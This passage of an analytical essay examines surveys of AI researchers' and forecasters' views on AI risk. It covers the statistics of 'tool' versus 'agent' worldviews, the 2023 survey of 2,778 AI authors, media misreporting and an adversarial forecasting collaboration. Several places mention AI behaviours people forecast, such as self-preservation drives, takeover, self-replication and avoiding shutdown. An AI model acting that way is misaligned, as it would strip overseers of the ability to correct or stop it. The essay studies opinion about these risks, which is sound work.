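Some participants also accepted only one of the agent view's two statements. Only 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge, so at least 26% agreed that researchers should be concerned without agreeing about the drives. They may have been unsure about the drives, or worried about something else. One participant, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, answered that it "stems from rogue AI", and said the real danger was slow structural harm to society, such as growing inequality and the loss of a shared picture of the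 world. Another thought the most pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically. Neither worldview describes these two people well, because they worry about AI but not about AI agents.

These figures also limit how many participants could have fitted a worldview completely. At most 23% could have held the tool view without agreeing that researchers should be concerned, and at most 51% could have agreed with both agent statements. That leaves at least 26% who fitted neither. The test is strict, since a single neutral answer is enough to fail it, but the 26% minimum holds however the answers were correlated.

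### Linked statements and groups of people

Field's main evidence for two worldviews is a diagram that links two statements when the answers to them have a correlation of at least 0.25. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when people who agree more with one statement tend to agree more with the other, negative when they tend to agree less with the other, and 0 when there is neither tendency. In the diagram, the statements that make up each worldview are linked to one another.

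Field's diagram links survey statements, but the claim that experts cluster needs evidence from a network that links people. *Identifying opinion-based groups from survey data* (MacCarron, Maher and Quayle, 2020) shows that the same survey can produce both kinds of network, and that they can be quite different. One links statements according to how people respond to them, and shows which attitudes tend to go together. The other links participants who gave enough of the same answers, and can reveal groups with shared opinions.

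Height and weight, for example, are correlated, and a diagram of bodily measurements would link them, along with shoe size and arm length. But most people are of roughly average size, and many are tall and thin or short and heavy, so these correlations don't mean that humanity consists of large people and small people with few in between.

The statements would also be very strongly correlated if half of the experts held every tool belief and the other half held every agent belief. So the links in Field's diagram are compatible with either two groups or one continuous range. The simplest first test would be to give each participant a total score from tool to agent and plot the scores. Two humps with a dip between them would suggest two groups, and a single hump would suggest a range.

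Using a clustering algorithm to divide the participants in two wouldn't show whether they form two distinct camps. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, a study of American public opinion, point out that a standard clustering method made to find two clusters in a single, continuous cloud of opinions will cut it through the middle, putting people just either side of the cut in different clusters although they agree about nearly everything. Methods that test whether groups exist at all, such as latent class analysis, need relatively large samples, as Bonazza, Sorgente and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond one-size-fits-all evidence*, and this survey had only 111 participants.

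### How many people would hold mixed views

The correlations allow an estimate of how many people would answer from the same side on several questions, but the estimate requires an assumption about how opinions are distributed.

Suppose that opinions on each question follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that they also vary together in the standard way that statisticians call multivariate normal. Score every question so that higher means closer to the agent view, and call a person consistent if they are on the same side of the median on every question. If two questions have a correlation of r, the share of consistent people is

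1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula has a geometric explanation. Each person is a dot on a graph, with their opinion on one question along the horizontal axis and their opinion on the other along the vertical axis. If the opinions are unrelated, the dots form a round cloud, and the two median lines cut it into four wedges of 90 degrees. Two opposite wedges hold the consistent people, who make up half the total. If the opinions are correlated, the cloud is a slanted oval. Stretching it back into a circle tilts the median lines, which widens each consistent wedge to 90 degrees plus arcsin(r) and narrows the other two. At r = 0.4, each consistent wedge is about 114 degrees, so the two take up 63% of the circle.

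SAS's *Compute multivariate normal orthant probabilities* credits an 1898 version of this result to Sheppard. His formula gives the chance that both values are below the middle. The chance that both are above it is the same, so doubling the formula gives the share of consistent people.

A little counting extends the result to three questions. With only two sides to choose from, nobody can be on a different side for each of three questions. Everyone therefore matches either on all three pairs of questions or on exactly one pair. If p is the share of people who match on any given pair and a is the share who match on all three, then 3p = 3a + (1 − a), so a = (3p − 1)/2. Putting the two-question formula in place of p gives

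1/4 + 3·arcsin(r)/(2π)

when all three correlations equal r. Doubling the three-variable formula in Weisstein's *Trivariate Normal Distribution* gives the same answer.

The table applies these formulas to several correlations. Field lists five statements under the two worldviews, and the figures for five questions come from numerical integration.

| Correlation between every pair of questions | Consistent on two questions | Consistent on three | Consistent on five |
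|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 0.25 (Field's threshold for a link) | 58% | 37% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 45% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 33% |

If answers to three questions had a correlation of 0.4, 55% of people would side with one camp on some questions and the other camp on the rest. At a correlation of 0.25, 63% would. With five questions, roughly three-quarters or more would be mixed in this way. For 90% of people to side with the same camp on just two questions, the correlation would have to be about 0.95.

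These percentages are illustrations, not estimates of what Field's participants believed. Real opinions may not follow a bell curve, and the links in Field's diagram may not all be equally strong. A five-point scale also tends to make correlations look somewhat weaker than a finer scale would, so the true shares of people with consistent views may be a little higher than the measured correlations imply.

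The main result doesn't depend on the bell curve, though. Suppose instead that nobody has a middling opinion and every question splits people evenly into two sides. The share of people who take the same side on two questions is then (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between the answers. At a correlation of 0.4, that is 70%. On three questions it falls to 55%, so 45% of people would still be mixed.

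Everyone might still belong to one of two camps but answer some questions carelessly or disagree with their camp now and then. With equal camps and questions that split evenly, a correlation of 0.4 would arise if each answer had about an 82% chance of matching the person's camp, and a correlation of 0.25 if the chance were 75%. The camps would then be real, but a journalist who inferred a researcher's answers from their camp would be wrong about 18% to 25% of the time.

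### Mixed or merely close to the middle

The formulas count a person as mixed even if they are only slightly above the median on one question and slightly below it on another, though "intermediate" describes such a person better. Requiring clearer opinions changes the results considerably.

Suppose answers to a question follow a bell curve, and a clear opinion is one at least half a standard deviation from the middle. About 62% of people then have a clear opinion on that question. If answers to two such questions have a correlation of 0.4, around 30% of people have clear opinions on the same side for both, around 10% have clear opinions on opposite sides, and the other 60% are near the middle on at least one. If experts are spread out like this, clear members of the two camps outnumber people with strongly mixed views by about three to one. But the largest group is people without a clear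 opinion on one or both questions, and the two worldviews describe them least well.

It is hard to identify people with mixed or intermediate views from a five-point survey. Someone who chooses 3 for "self-preservation and control drives will emerge" may expect weak drives (an intermediate view), be torn between strong drives and none (an uncertain view), or have no view at all. The average rating for a statement combines all of these responses with those of people who clearly agreed or disagreed.

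### The case for two worldviews

Field's correlations are still worth taking seriously. They suggest that knowing whether someone believed people could turn AI off helps somewhat in guessing whether they thought the risks were overstated. This pattern makes sense because a person who thinks of AI as a tool has good reason to think that people will remain able to turn it off, and therefore that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated.

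Participants' answers also correlated with their preferences about AGI, which Field found was one of the strongest relationships in the survey. People who wanted more powerful and general systems as fast as possible had markedly different technical beliefs from people who thought nobody should ever build AGI. This is roughly what one would expect, since anyone who thinks AI is uncontrollable has a strong reason not to hurry. But comparing these two groups shows little about how many people hold views between theirs.

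Baldassarri and Gelman argue more generally that correlation matters even without separate groups. Suppose half of a population prefers green to yellow and half prefers circles to triangles. If the preferences are unrelated, a quarter will like green circles, and many people who disagree about color will agree about shape. If the preferences are perfectly correlated, everyone likes either green circles or yellow triangles, and people who disagree about one thing disagree about both. Opinion on each question is as divided as before, but the society is more polarized because people have fewer allies on the other side.

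If AI researchers answered five questions and the correlation between answers was 0.4, their average positions would be spread about 60% more widely than if the answers were unrelated. More researchers would disagree with each other about nearly everything, and their disputes would be harder to settle. But the averages would still form one hump, with more researchers near the middle than at either end. Field's two worldviews may describe the ends of that range well.

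Baldassarri and Gelman's own data show that such a description can identify a group accurately and still be a poor guide to any given member's opinions. Republicans and Democrats are real groups, with members, candidates and money. Yet in 2004, 85% of self-declared Republicans either did not call themselves conservative or took a nonconservative position on at least one of abortion, affirmative action and health insurance. Between 1972 and 2004, the average correlation between party and opinion on 47 issues was only about 0.17.

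### Familiarity with AI safety

Field's explanation for the two worldviews is that many skeptics haven't encountered the main ideas in AI safety. Participants who knew safety concepts better tended to be more concerned. One such concept is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of participants knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract says that only 21% had *heard* of it, which seems to be a slip, because elsewhere Field counts 63% as unfamiliar with it.)

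Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew about it, 15% thought people could always just turn off an AI, compared with 41% of the others. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, even though the 15% is only about four people. The gap for instrumental convergence was smaller. Of those who knew the concept, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. The 29% is only about seven of 23 people, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

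Participants who knew about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think that the risks were overstated (correlation −0.23). By the two-question formula, guessing whether a participant thought the risks were overstated from their familiarity with the concept would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The correlation doesn't show that learning about safety makes people worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it.

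Field's reading experiment partly tested this. Participants read one of four short texts, one of them a control. The others included an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about alignment and a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Concern rose slightly afterward, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field takes this resistance as support for "robust, coherent and distinct worldviews". Another explanation is that a text read in under five minutes seldom changes an expert's mind, whether or not the expert has a worldview. Only 87 participants reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 per text if Field divided them evenly, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

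At least 14% of respondents accepted much of the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing its name, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation would emerge and 63% were unfamiliar with the term. Classifying respondents by whether they know the term would place this group among the skeptics.

### Where professional groups agreed

Field also divided the participants into academics, people in industry and AI safety researchers. The three groups responded similarly to some statements. Agreement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks was high in all three, and their answers were also similar on whether some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. Overall, 57% agreed that they may be. Answers to this question had little connection with answers to the others, so knowing a participant's worldview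 would not help a reader guess their answer. Two people with opposite views about the off switch could easily agree about the moral status of AI.

Only 17% of participants agreed that safety work slows progress and wastes time, which Field considers especially notable for people in industry. Far more, 43%, thought the risks were overstated, so most people who held the tool view did not have contempt for safety research.

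Comparisons involving the safety researchers need particular care because there were probably only seven or eight of them. This number is inferred from the percentages and averages that Field gives for the group. In a group that small, one person's answer changes a percentage by 12.5 to about 14 points, so a single unusual opinion would noticeably change the group's results.

The survey included too few safety researchers to account for the high overall level of concern. If there were eight of them and all eight agreed that researchers should be concerned, about 75% of the other respondents must have agreed as well.

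Self-selection is a bigger problem. About nine in ten of the people Field invited did not take part, and Field acknowledges that experts with an interest in AI safety may have been more willing to respond. That could make the sample more concerned than AI experts generally. If people with strong views in either direction were more likely to respond, the survey would also overrepresent the ends of the range, making opinion look more divided and the correlations stronger than they are among AI experts as a whole.

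### How worldviews became camps

Economists who cited Field's result made it simpler and more dramatic. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) states in a footnote to its April 2026 version that Field identified "two polarized camps" among AI experts, one with a low P(doom) that sees AI as a controllable tool and one with a high P(doom) that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Field reported no P(doom) answers. The survey also did not show that the experts were polarized in the sense of forming two groups with a gap between them, though Field's own statement that experts "cluster" made it easy to misread the result that way.

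The footnote's link between control and P(doom) sounds natural, but Growiec and Prettner's own model shows why it can fail. They calculate P(doom) from four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over the main decisions, that its goals are bad for humanity, and that, if its goals start out good, they later go wrong and nobody can correct them. (Transformative AI is AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.)

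In one of their illustrations, transformative AI is certain to arrive and has an 80% chance of taking over, but the last two probabilities are each 10%, so P(doom) is about 15%. In another, AI is also certain to arrive and has a 30% chance of taking over, but the last two probabilities are 30% and 50%, so P(doom) is about 20%. The person who thinks people will probably lose control of AI has the lower P(doom) because that person expects the AI to treat humanity well.

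## A survey of 2,778 AI authors in which many optimists also see a risk of catastrophe

The five-point ratings in Field's survey could not distinguish a researcher who expects AI to turn out moderately well from one who is torn between a wonderful outcome and a terrible one. A much larger survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), made this distinction possible by asking 2,778 AI researchers for probabilities in October 2023. About two-thirds thought good long-run outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

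The lead author, Katja Grace, runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI that also conducted surveys in 2016 and 2022. The survey's design has aged much better than its forecasts from 2023, which are now mainly of historical interest. For example, respondents expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems, but rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason Patel shortened his timelines in 2026.

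### Who answered which questions

Grace and her coauthors looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 people, offered each $50, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% responded. Most were not regular participants in the debate about AI risk, since only about 10% said they had taken a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

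To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues gave most questions to a random subset of participants. They also wrote several versions of some questions and randomly assigned participants to one version. If two versions get very different answers, the wording is almost certainly responsible, because the two groups are otherwise alike.

With this design, few people answered any given pair of questions. For instance, 299 people judged an argument about takeoff and 675 chose their preferred speed of AI progress. If separate random draws decided who got each question, only about 73 people answered both. So although the sample is 25 times the size of Field's, it is less useful than that suggests for testing whether researchers' answers to different questions correlate.

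### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

Nearly all participants answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" on humanity. They assumed that it would exist at some point, meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a somewhat stricter milestone than AGI. They then divided 100% among five possible effects. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results for 2,704 people.

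| Long-run effect on humanity | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (for example, human flourishing grows rapidly) | 10% | 23% |
| Good on balance | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad on balance | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (such as human extinction) | 5% | 9% |

Answers to the question can distinguish intermediate views from uncertain ones. A researcher who puts 60% on "more or less neutral" and 20% on each of the outcomes beside it has an intermediate view, while one who puts 45% on each extreme and splits the rest is uncertain. The answers can't identify mixed views, though, because respondents report what they expect but not why. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff and easy alignment could give the same five numbers as someone who expects a gradual takeoff and difficult alignment.

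Grace and colleagues call participants net optimists if they gave the two good outcomes more total probability than the two bad ones. By this rule, 68% were net optimists, and 48% of those gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. About a third of all participants (48% of 68%) were therefore optimists who also saw a substantial risk of catastrophe.

Across the whole sample, 58% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so net optimists made up more than half of that group. If a journalist called everyone who saw at least a 5% chance of catastrophe a doomer, most of the people given that label would be people who expected AI to turn out well.

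Among respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely than good, 59% also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. This 59% made up at most 19% of the whole sample. The share could be lower because some respondents who weren't net optimists may have given good and bad outcomes equal weight.

About 64% of respondents gave more than zero probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome, so at most 36% can have given zero to the extremely bad one. LeCun's "zero concerns" about extinction was therefore a minority position among these researchers, though possibly a large minority.

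Five percent is a low threshold for calling a view uncertain. An optimist who gives a 5% chance to extinction and 95% to good outcomes is quite confident, and differs a good deal from someone who gives 45% to each extreme. But the optimist also disagrees with anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary, and that disagreement could easily affect what the optimist wants done about AI.

Some respondents may also have written 5% when they meant something much smaller. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates put the risk from AI almost a million times lower after seeing examples of improbable events. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace replies that a person who thinks the chance is one in a million would naturally enter 0% or 1%. Grace adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had probably seen such examples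 before, gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show what AI researchers would have written if they had seen the examples.

### Worried people who don't want a slowdown

One question asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make participants most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the 675 people who answered, 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". The three middle options were the most popular, whereas a split between a camp that wanted to accelerate and a camp that wanted to stop would have produced a dip in the middle.

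Only 35% of participants wanted slower progress, even though they had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. That assumption removes the worry that a careless developer would overtake a careful one that slowed down, a worry that divided many of the people who replied to Tegmark.

If 58% of researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome and 35% wanted slower AI progress, then at least 23% gave that chance but did not want slower progress. About 70% thought society should give safety research higher priority, so at least 35% wanted this without wanting slower progress. (A different random subset answered the question about safety research, so this minimum could be off by a few points.) It would therefore often be wrong to infer that a researcher who supports more safety research also supports a slowdown.

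Participants also read Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. According to AI Impacts, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems, about the same as the 30% who thought it less valuable. A researcher who believes that alignment is crucial but that the relevant systems are decades away could sensibly call the problem important and hard, but less valuable to work on today.

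Timelines can get shorter while concern about danger falls. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, while the share of people who gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. If shorter timelines always went with a higher P(doom), that share should have risen. These are totals for two different samples, so they don't show how any individual's views changed. But Grace and colleagues have made their anonymized data public, and about 1,700 people answered both the question about this milestone's date and the question about outcomes, so anyone could check how strongly the two are correlated.

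### Takeoff as an argument and as a forecast

Three groups, each of about 300 people, answered different questions about takeoff. The first group judged the argument that a feedback loop could cause an intelligence explosion, making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years once AI does nearly all research and development. The median answer was that the argument had "about even" odds of being broadly right, but only 24% chose that option, while 47% thought it unlikely to be right and 29% thought it likely.

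The second group estimated the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, after high-level machine intelligence arrived. Their median was 20% within two years of its arrival and 80% within thirty. The third group estimated the chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions, which is close to superintelligence. Their median was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

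These answers are compatible because the argument allows five years instead of two, and its conclusion is only that the loop *could* have this effect. But a reporter who saw only the first result might describe the typical AI researcher as undecided about an intelligence explosion, and one who saw only the third might call the same researcher a skeptic about fast takeoff. By the standards of *AI 2027*, "skeptic" would be the closer description, since Lifland's median for a comparable step was under two years.

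Where researchers work may matter more for their views on explosive growth than for their views on extinction risk. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier companies. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% among both university and industry researchers.

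### How wording moves people between camps

Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 people when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another 774 the same question about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly. The 69-year gap is therefore hard to explain as a difference in beliefs about AI. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a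 job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is especially hard to automate may have made full automation seem further off.

If 50% dates before 2050 counted as "short timelines", the first group would have short timelines and the second would have very long ones, even though people were assigned to the groups at random. VentureBeat used the earlier date for a headline about a 50% chance that AI would beat humans at all tasks in 20 years. A headline that put full automation in the next century would have been equally accurate.

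A second change was to the format of the question, with the milestone kept the same. About half of the participants saw fixed probabilities and filled in the years, for instance how long it would take until machines had a 50% chance of doing every task. The others saw fixed years and filled in the probabilities. The 50% date was 17 years away (2040) with the first format and 34 years away (2057) with the second.

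The combined dates also need care because they come from averaged curves. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, showing how the probability of the milestone rises over time, then averaged the curves. Suppose half of a group is certain a milestone will arrive in 2035 and the other half is certain of 2095. The average curve jumps to 50% in 2035 and stays there until 2095, so the group looks deeply uncertain even though nobody in it is. If one person switched sides, the 50% date could move by decades. Real answers are much more spread out than this, but a single date still can't show whether people are in two camps, in one broad range, or individually unsure.

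AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead. It combines the two questions and suggests saying that experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. A range is less likely to mislead, but it still doesn't separate disagreement among experts from each expert's own uncertainty.

P(doom) estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Besides the question with five outcomes, each participant received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

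| What participants gave a probability for | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, as one of five sharing 100% | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | 5% | 14% | 41% |

The third row should not have higher numbers than the second, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. It probably does because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. The first row should arguably have the highest numbers, since only there did people have to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, but it has the lowest. Perhaps people assign less probability to the worst outcome when they can see the other four they must also assign probability to. If a P(doom)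 of 10% made someone a doomer, 38% to 51% of the field would be doomers.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. They are also a problem for camp labels, because a label is accurate only if the person has a reasonably stable opinion. Many of these researchers seem to have worked out a number when they were asked for one.

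### How a 5% median became what "researchers say"

Grace and colleagues released their results in January 2024. A typical headline was Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, which reads as though researchers had agreed on a moderate level of alarm.

A median of 5% means only that at least half of the participants answered 5% or more and at least half answered 5% or less. On the question with five outcomes, 42% of participants gave the extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. About 20% gave it at least 5% but less than 10%, so the "5% camp" was smaller than the group on either side of it.

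Gizmodo's article also described the 5% as the chance that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, but the median answer to the question that mentioned loss of control was 10%. IFLScience called 5% the mean, but the mean was 16%. Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* correctly reported that a majority had answered 5% *or more*, but attached the figure to superintelligence, which no survey question covered. It also quoted Grace's view that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was much more telling than the exact percentage.

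TIME's September 2024 profile *Katja Grace* acknowledged that researchers' views vary widely but presented a large majority as a consensus, writing that "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". In the survey, 70% wanted to give it higher priority, 22% wanted about the same and 8% wanted less.

Describing the result as a "risk of extinction" is itself an interpretation, since the questions also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, and some participants wrote that they had other disasters in mind. AI Impacts concedes that this shorthand can mislead, because people may imagine quite different causes for extinction and for disempowerment.

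### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them "are asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He said almost any result from such questions could support alarming conclusions.

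He is right about the assumption. People who doubted that such machines would ever exist could say so when asked for a date, since "never" was an acceptable answer, but they could not say so when dividing 100% among outcomes. Someone who gave the milestone a 10% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if the milestone was reached, would have an overall estimate of 1%, but the survey would have recorded 10%.

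But the assumption probably didn't inflate the main result. The three separate questions about extinction didn't ask anyone to assume that the machines would exist, and the answers averaged 14% to 19%, compared with 9% for the question that did. Those three have a different weakness. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

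Most of AI Impacts' replies address a related suspicion, that worried people were more likely to respond. The invitation didn't mention risk. About 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, and they seldom skipped questions they saw. About half of the participants rated everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction. Most persuasively, people who had given the subject little or no thought had the same 5% median for extinction as everyone else, and they had no obvious reason to take part out of fear.

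Like Dietterich, some other people looked at the survey and left. Of the 3,270 people who opened it, 492 answered nothing. Even if all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, about 49% of the enlarged group would still have given it 5% or more. The views of the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey are much less certain. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. She was right, since authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as others to take part. But 59% of those who did gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same share as in the whole sample.

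Mitchell also pointed out that Grace and colleagues had not recruited from the main AI ethics conferences, such as FAccT, so the survey can't measure the size of the ethics camp. Still, many researchers recruited elsewhere shared that camp's concerns. Of the people who rated a list of future scenarios, 71% thought that AI worsening economic inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. At least 44% therefore had that level of concern about both.

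Dietterich complained more broadly that most people who answer such surveys don't analyze the risk carefully. AI Impacts largely agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that they refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. This defense works for a survey about opinion, as long as nobody reports the answers as measurements of the danger. A guess can be a poor estimate of the danger and still accurately record what the person thinks.

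### The 2024 results and a newer survey

AI Impacts has since released its 2024 results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle summarizes them as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so doubt about the outcome was still prominent a year later, and expected dates had moved closer again.

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Only 35% had preferred slower progress in 2023. Opinion may well have shifted in three years of rapid progress, but the two figures don't measure the shift, because the 2023 question was about the speed of AI progress in general and offered five speeds, none of which was a complete stop. A change of format can move a forecast by 17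 years, so it could also account for part of this difference. AI Impacts has repeated most of its questions almost word for word since 2016 for this reason. Asking the 2023 question again would be the simplest way to find out how many researchers have changed their minds.

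## Skeptical and concerned forecasters chosen because they disagreed

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict important events, recruited 11 "AI skeptics" and 11 "AI concerned" participants because their estimates of AI risk were far apart, and paid them to argue with each other for eight weeks. Debates like these can help explain why thoughtful people disagree, while a survey of thousands mainly shows how widely opinions vary.

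The two labels predicted participants' answers about human extinction this century very well, because the institute had chosen people by those answers. They were much worse at predicting what participants expected from AI in general.

### How the institute chose the groups

The project was an adversarial collaboration, a technique in which researchers with clashing theories design studies together to test their competing predictions (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*). In the institute's version, each side had to describe the other's views fairly, and both looked for evidence that would change their minds.

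Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 11 skeptics for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and two were domain experts. All 11 had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The institute expected each of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It started its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

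The project defined "existential catastrophe" narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This excluded a future in which AI ruled over a large and fairly prosperous human population, though many people would include that in their P(doom). One concerned participant lowered their forecast during the project by moving some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", so the lower forecast is little evidence that they had become less worried.

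| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The groups' medians are far apart, but by the end the highest estimate among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%. The forecaster who gave 2.4% was 0.4 percentage points from that skeptic and more than 50 from another member of the concerned group. The skeptics' initial estimates also varied widely, with the highest 30 million times the lowest.

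Several skeptics were uneasy about the label. One, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, identified as concerned about risk and only "technically" a skeptic. Another wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A third thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. A reader who took "skeptic" to mean someone opposed to precautions would misjudge all three.

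### Eight weeks of argument

The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a call with a member of the other group, in which the two summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Most of the skeptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere.

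The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI risk. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and AI risk was suddenly getting a lot of attention. One participant went from 60% to 30% partly because a slowdown now looked more achievable. Among the skeptics, five forecasts rose and four fell, not counting one that rose only because of a typing error.

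Such stubbornness is common in adversarial collaborations, but not universal. Isch and colleagues asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two sides disagreed. At the end of the project, each side could list the other's best arguments in roughly the form the other side would have used. This counts against applying Field's explanation, that many skeptics haven't encountered the main ideas in AI safety, to the 11 skeptics here. They had read about those ideas and could explain instrumental convergence, and their median forecast was still 0.12%.

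Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the groups began with different assumptions about the world. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that predictions based on long theoretical arguments usually fail. Concerned participants were more willing to trust such arguments and pointed out that when a more intelligent species, such as humans, arrives, other species have often gone extinct as a result.

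One concerned participant noticed that the groups also calculated the risk in opposite ways. Skeptics multiplied the probabilities of the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiplied the probabilities of the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. Two people who each assumed five independent steps with even chances could therefore end up with opposite labels, because the first method would put the probability of extinction at about 3% and the second at about 97%.

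### Why no crux closed much of the gap

The institute and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events that might happen by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider an existential catastrophe if that event happened.

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 1% chance of catastrophe and Bob thinks there is a 40% chance, but they agree that catastrophe is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. Whether that growth happens is an ideal crux, because it accounts for their whole disagreement and will be known by 2030.

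None of the questions came close to this. The best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

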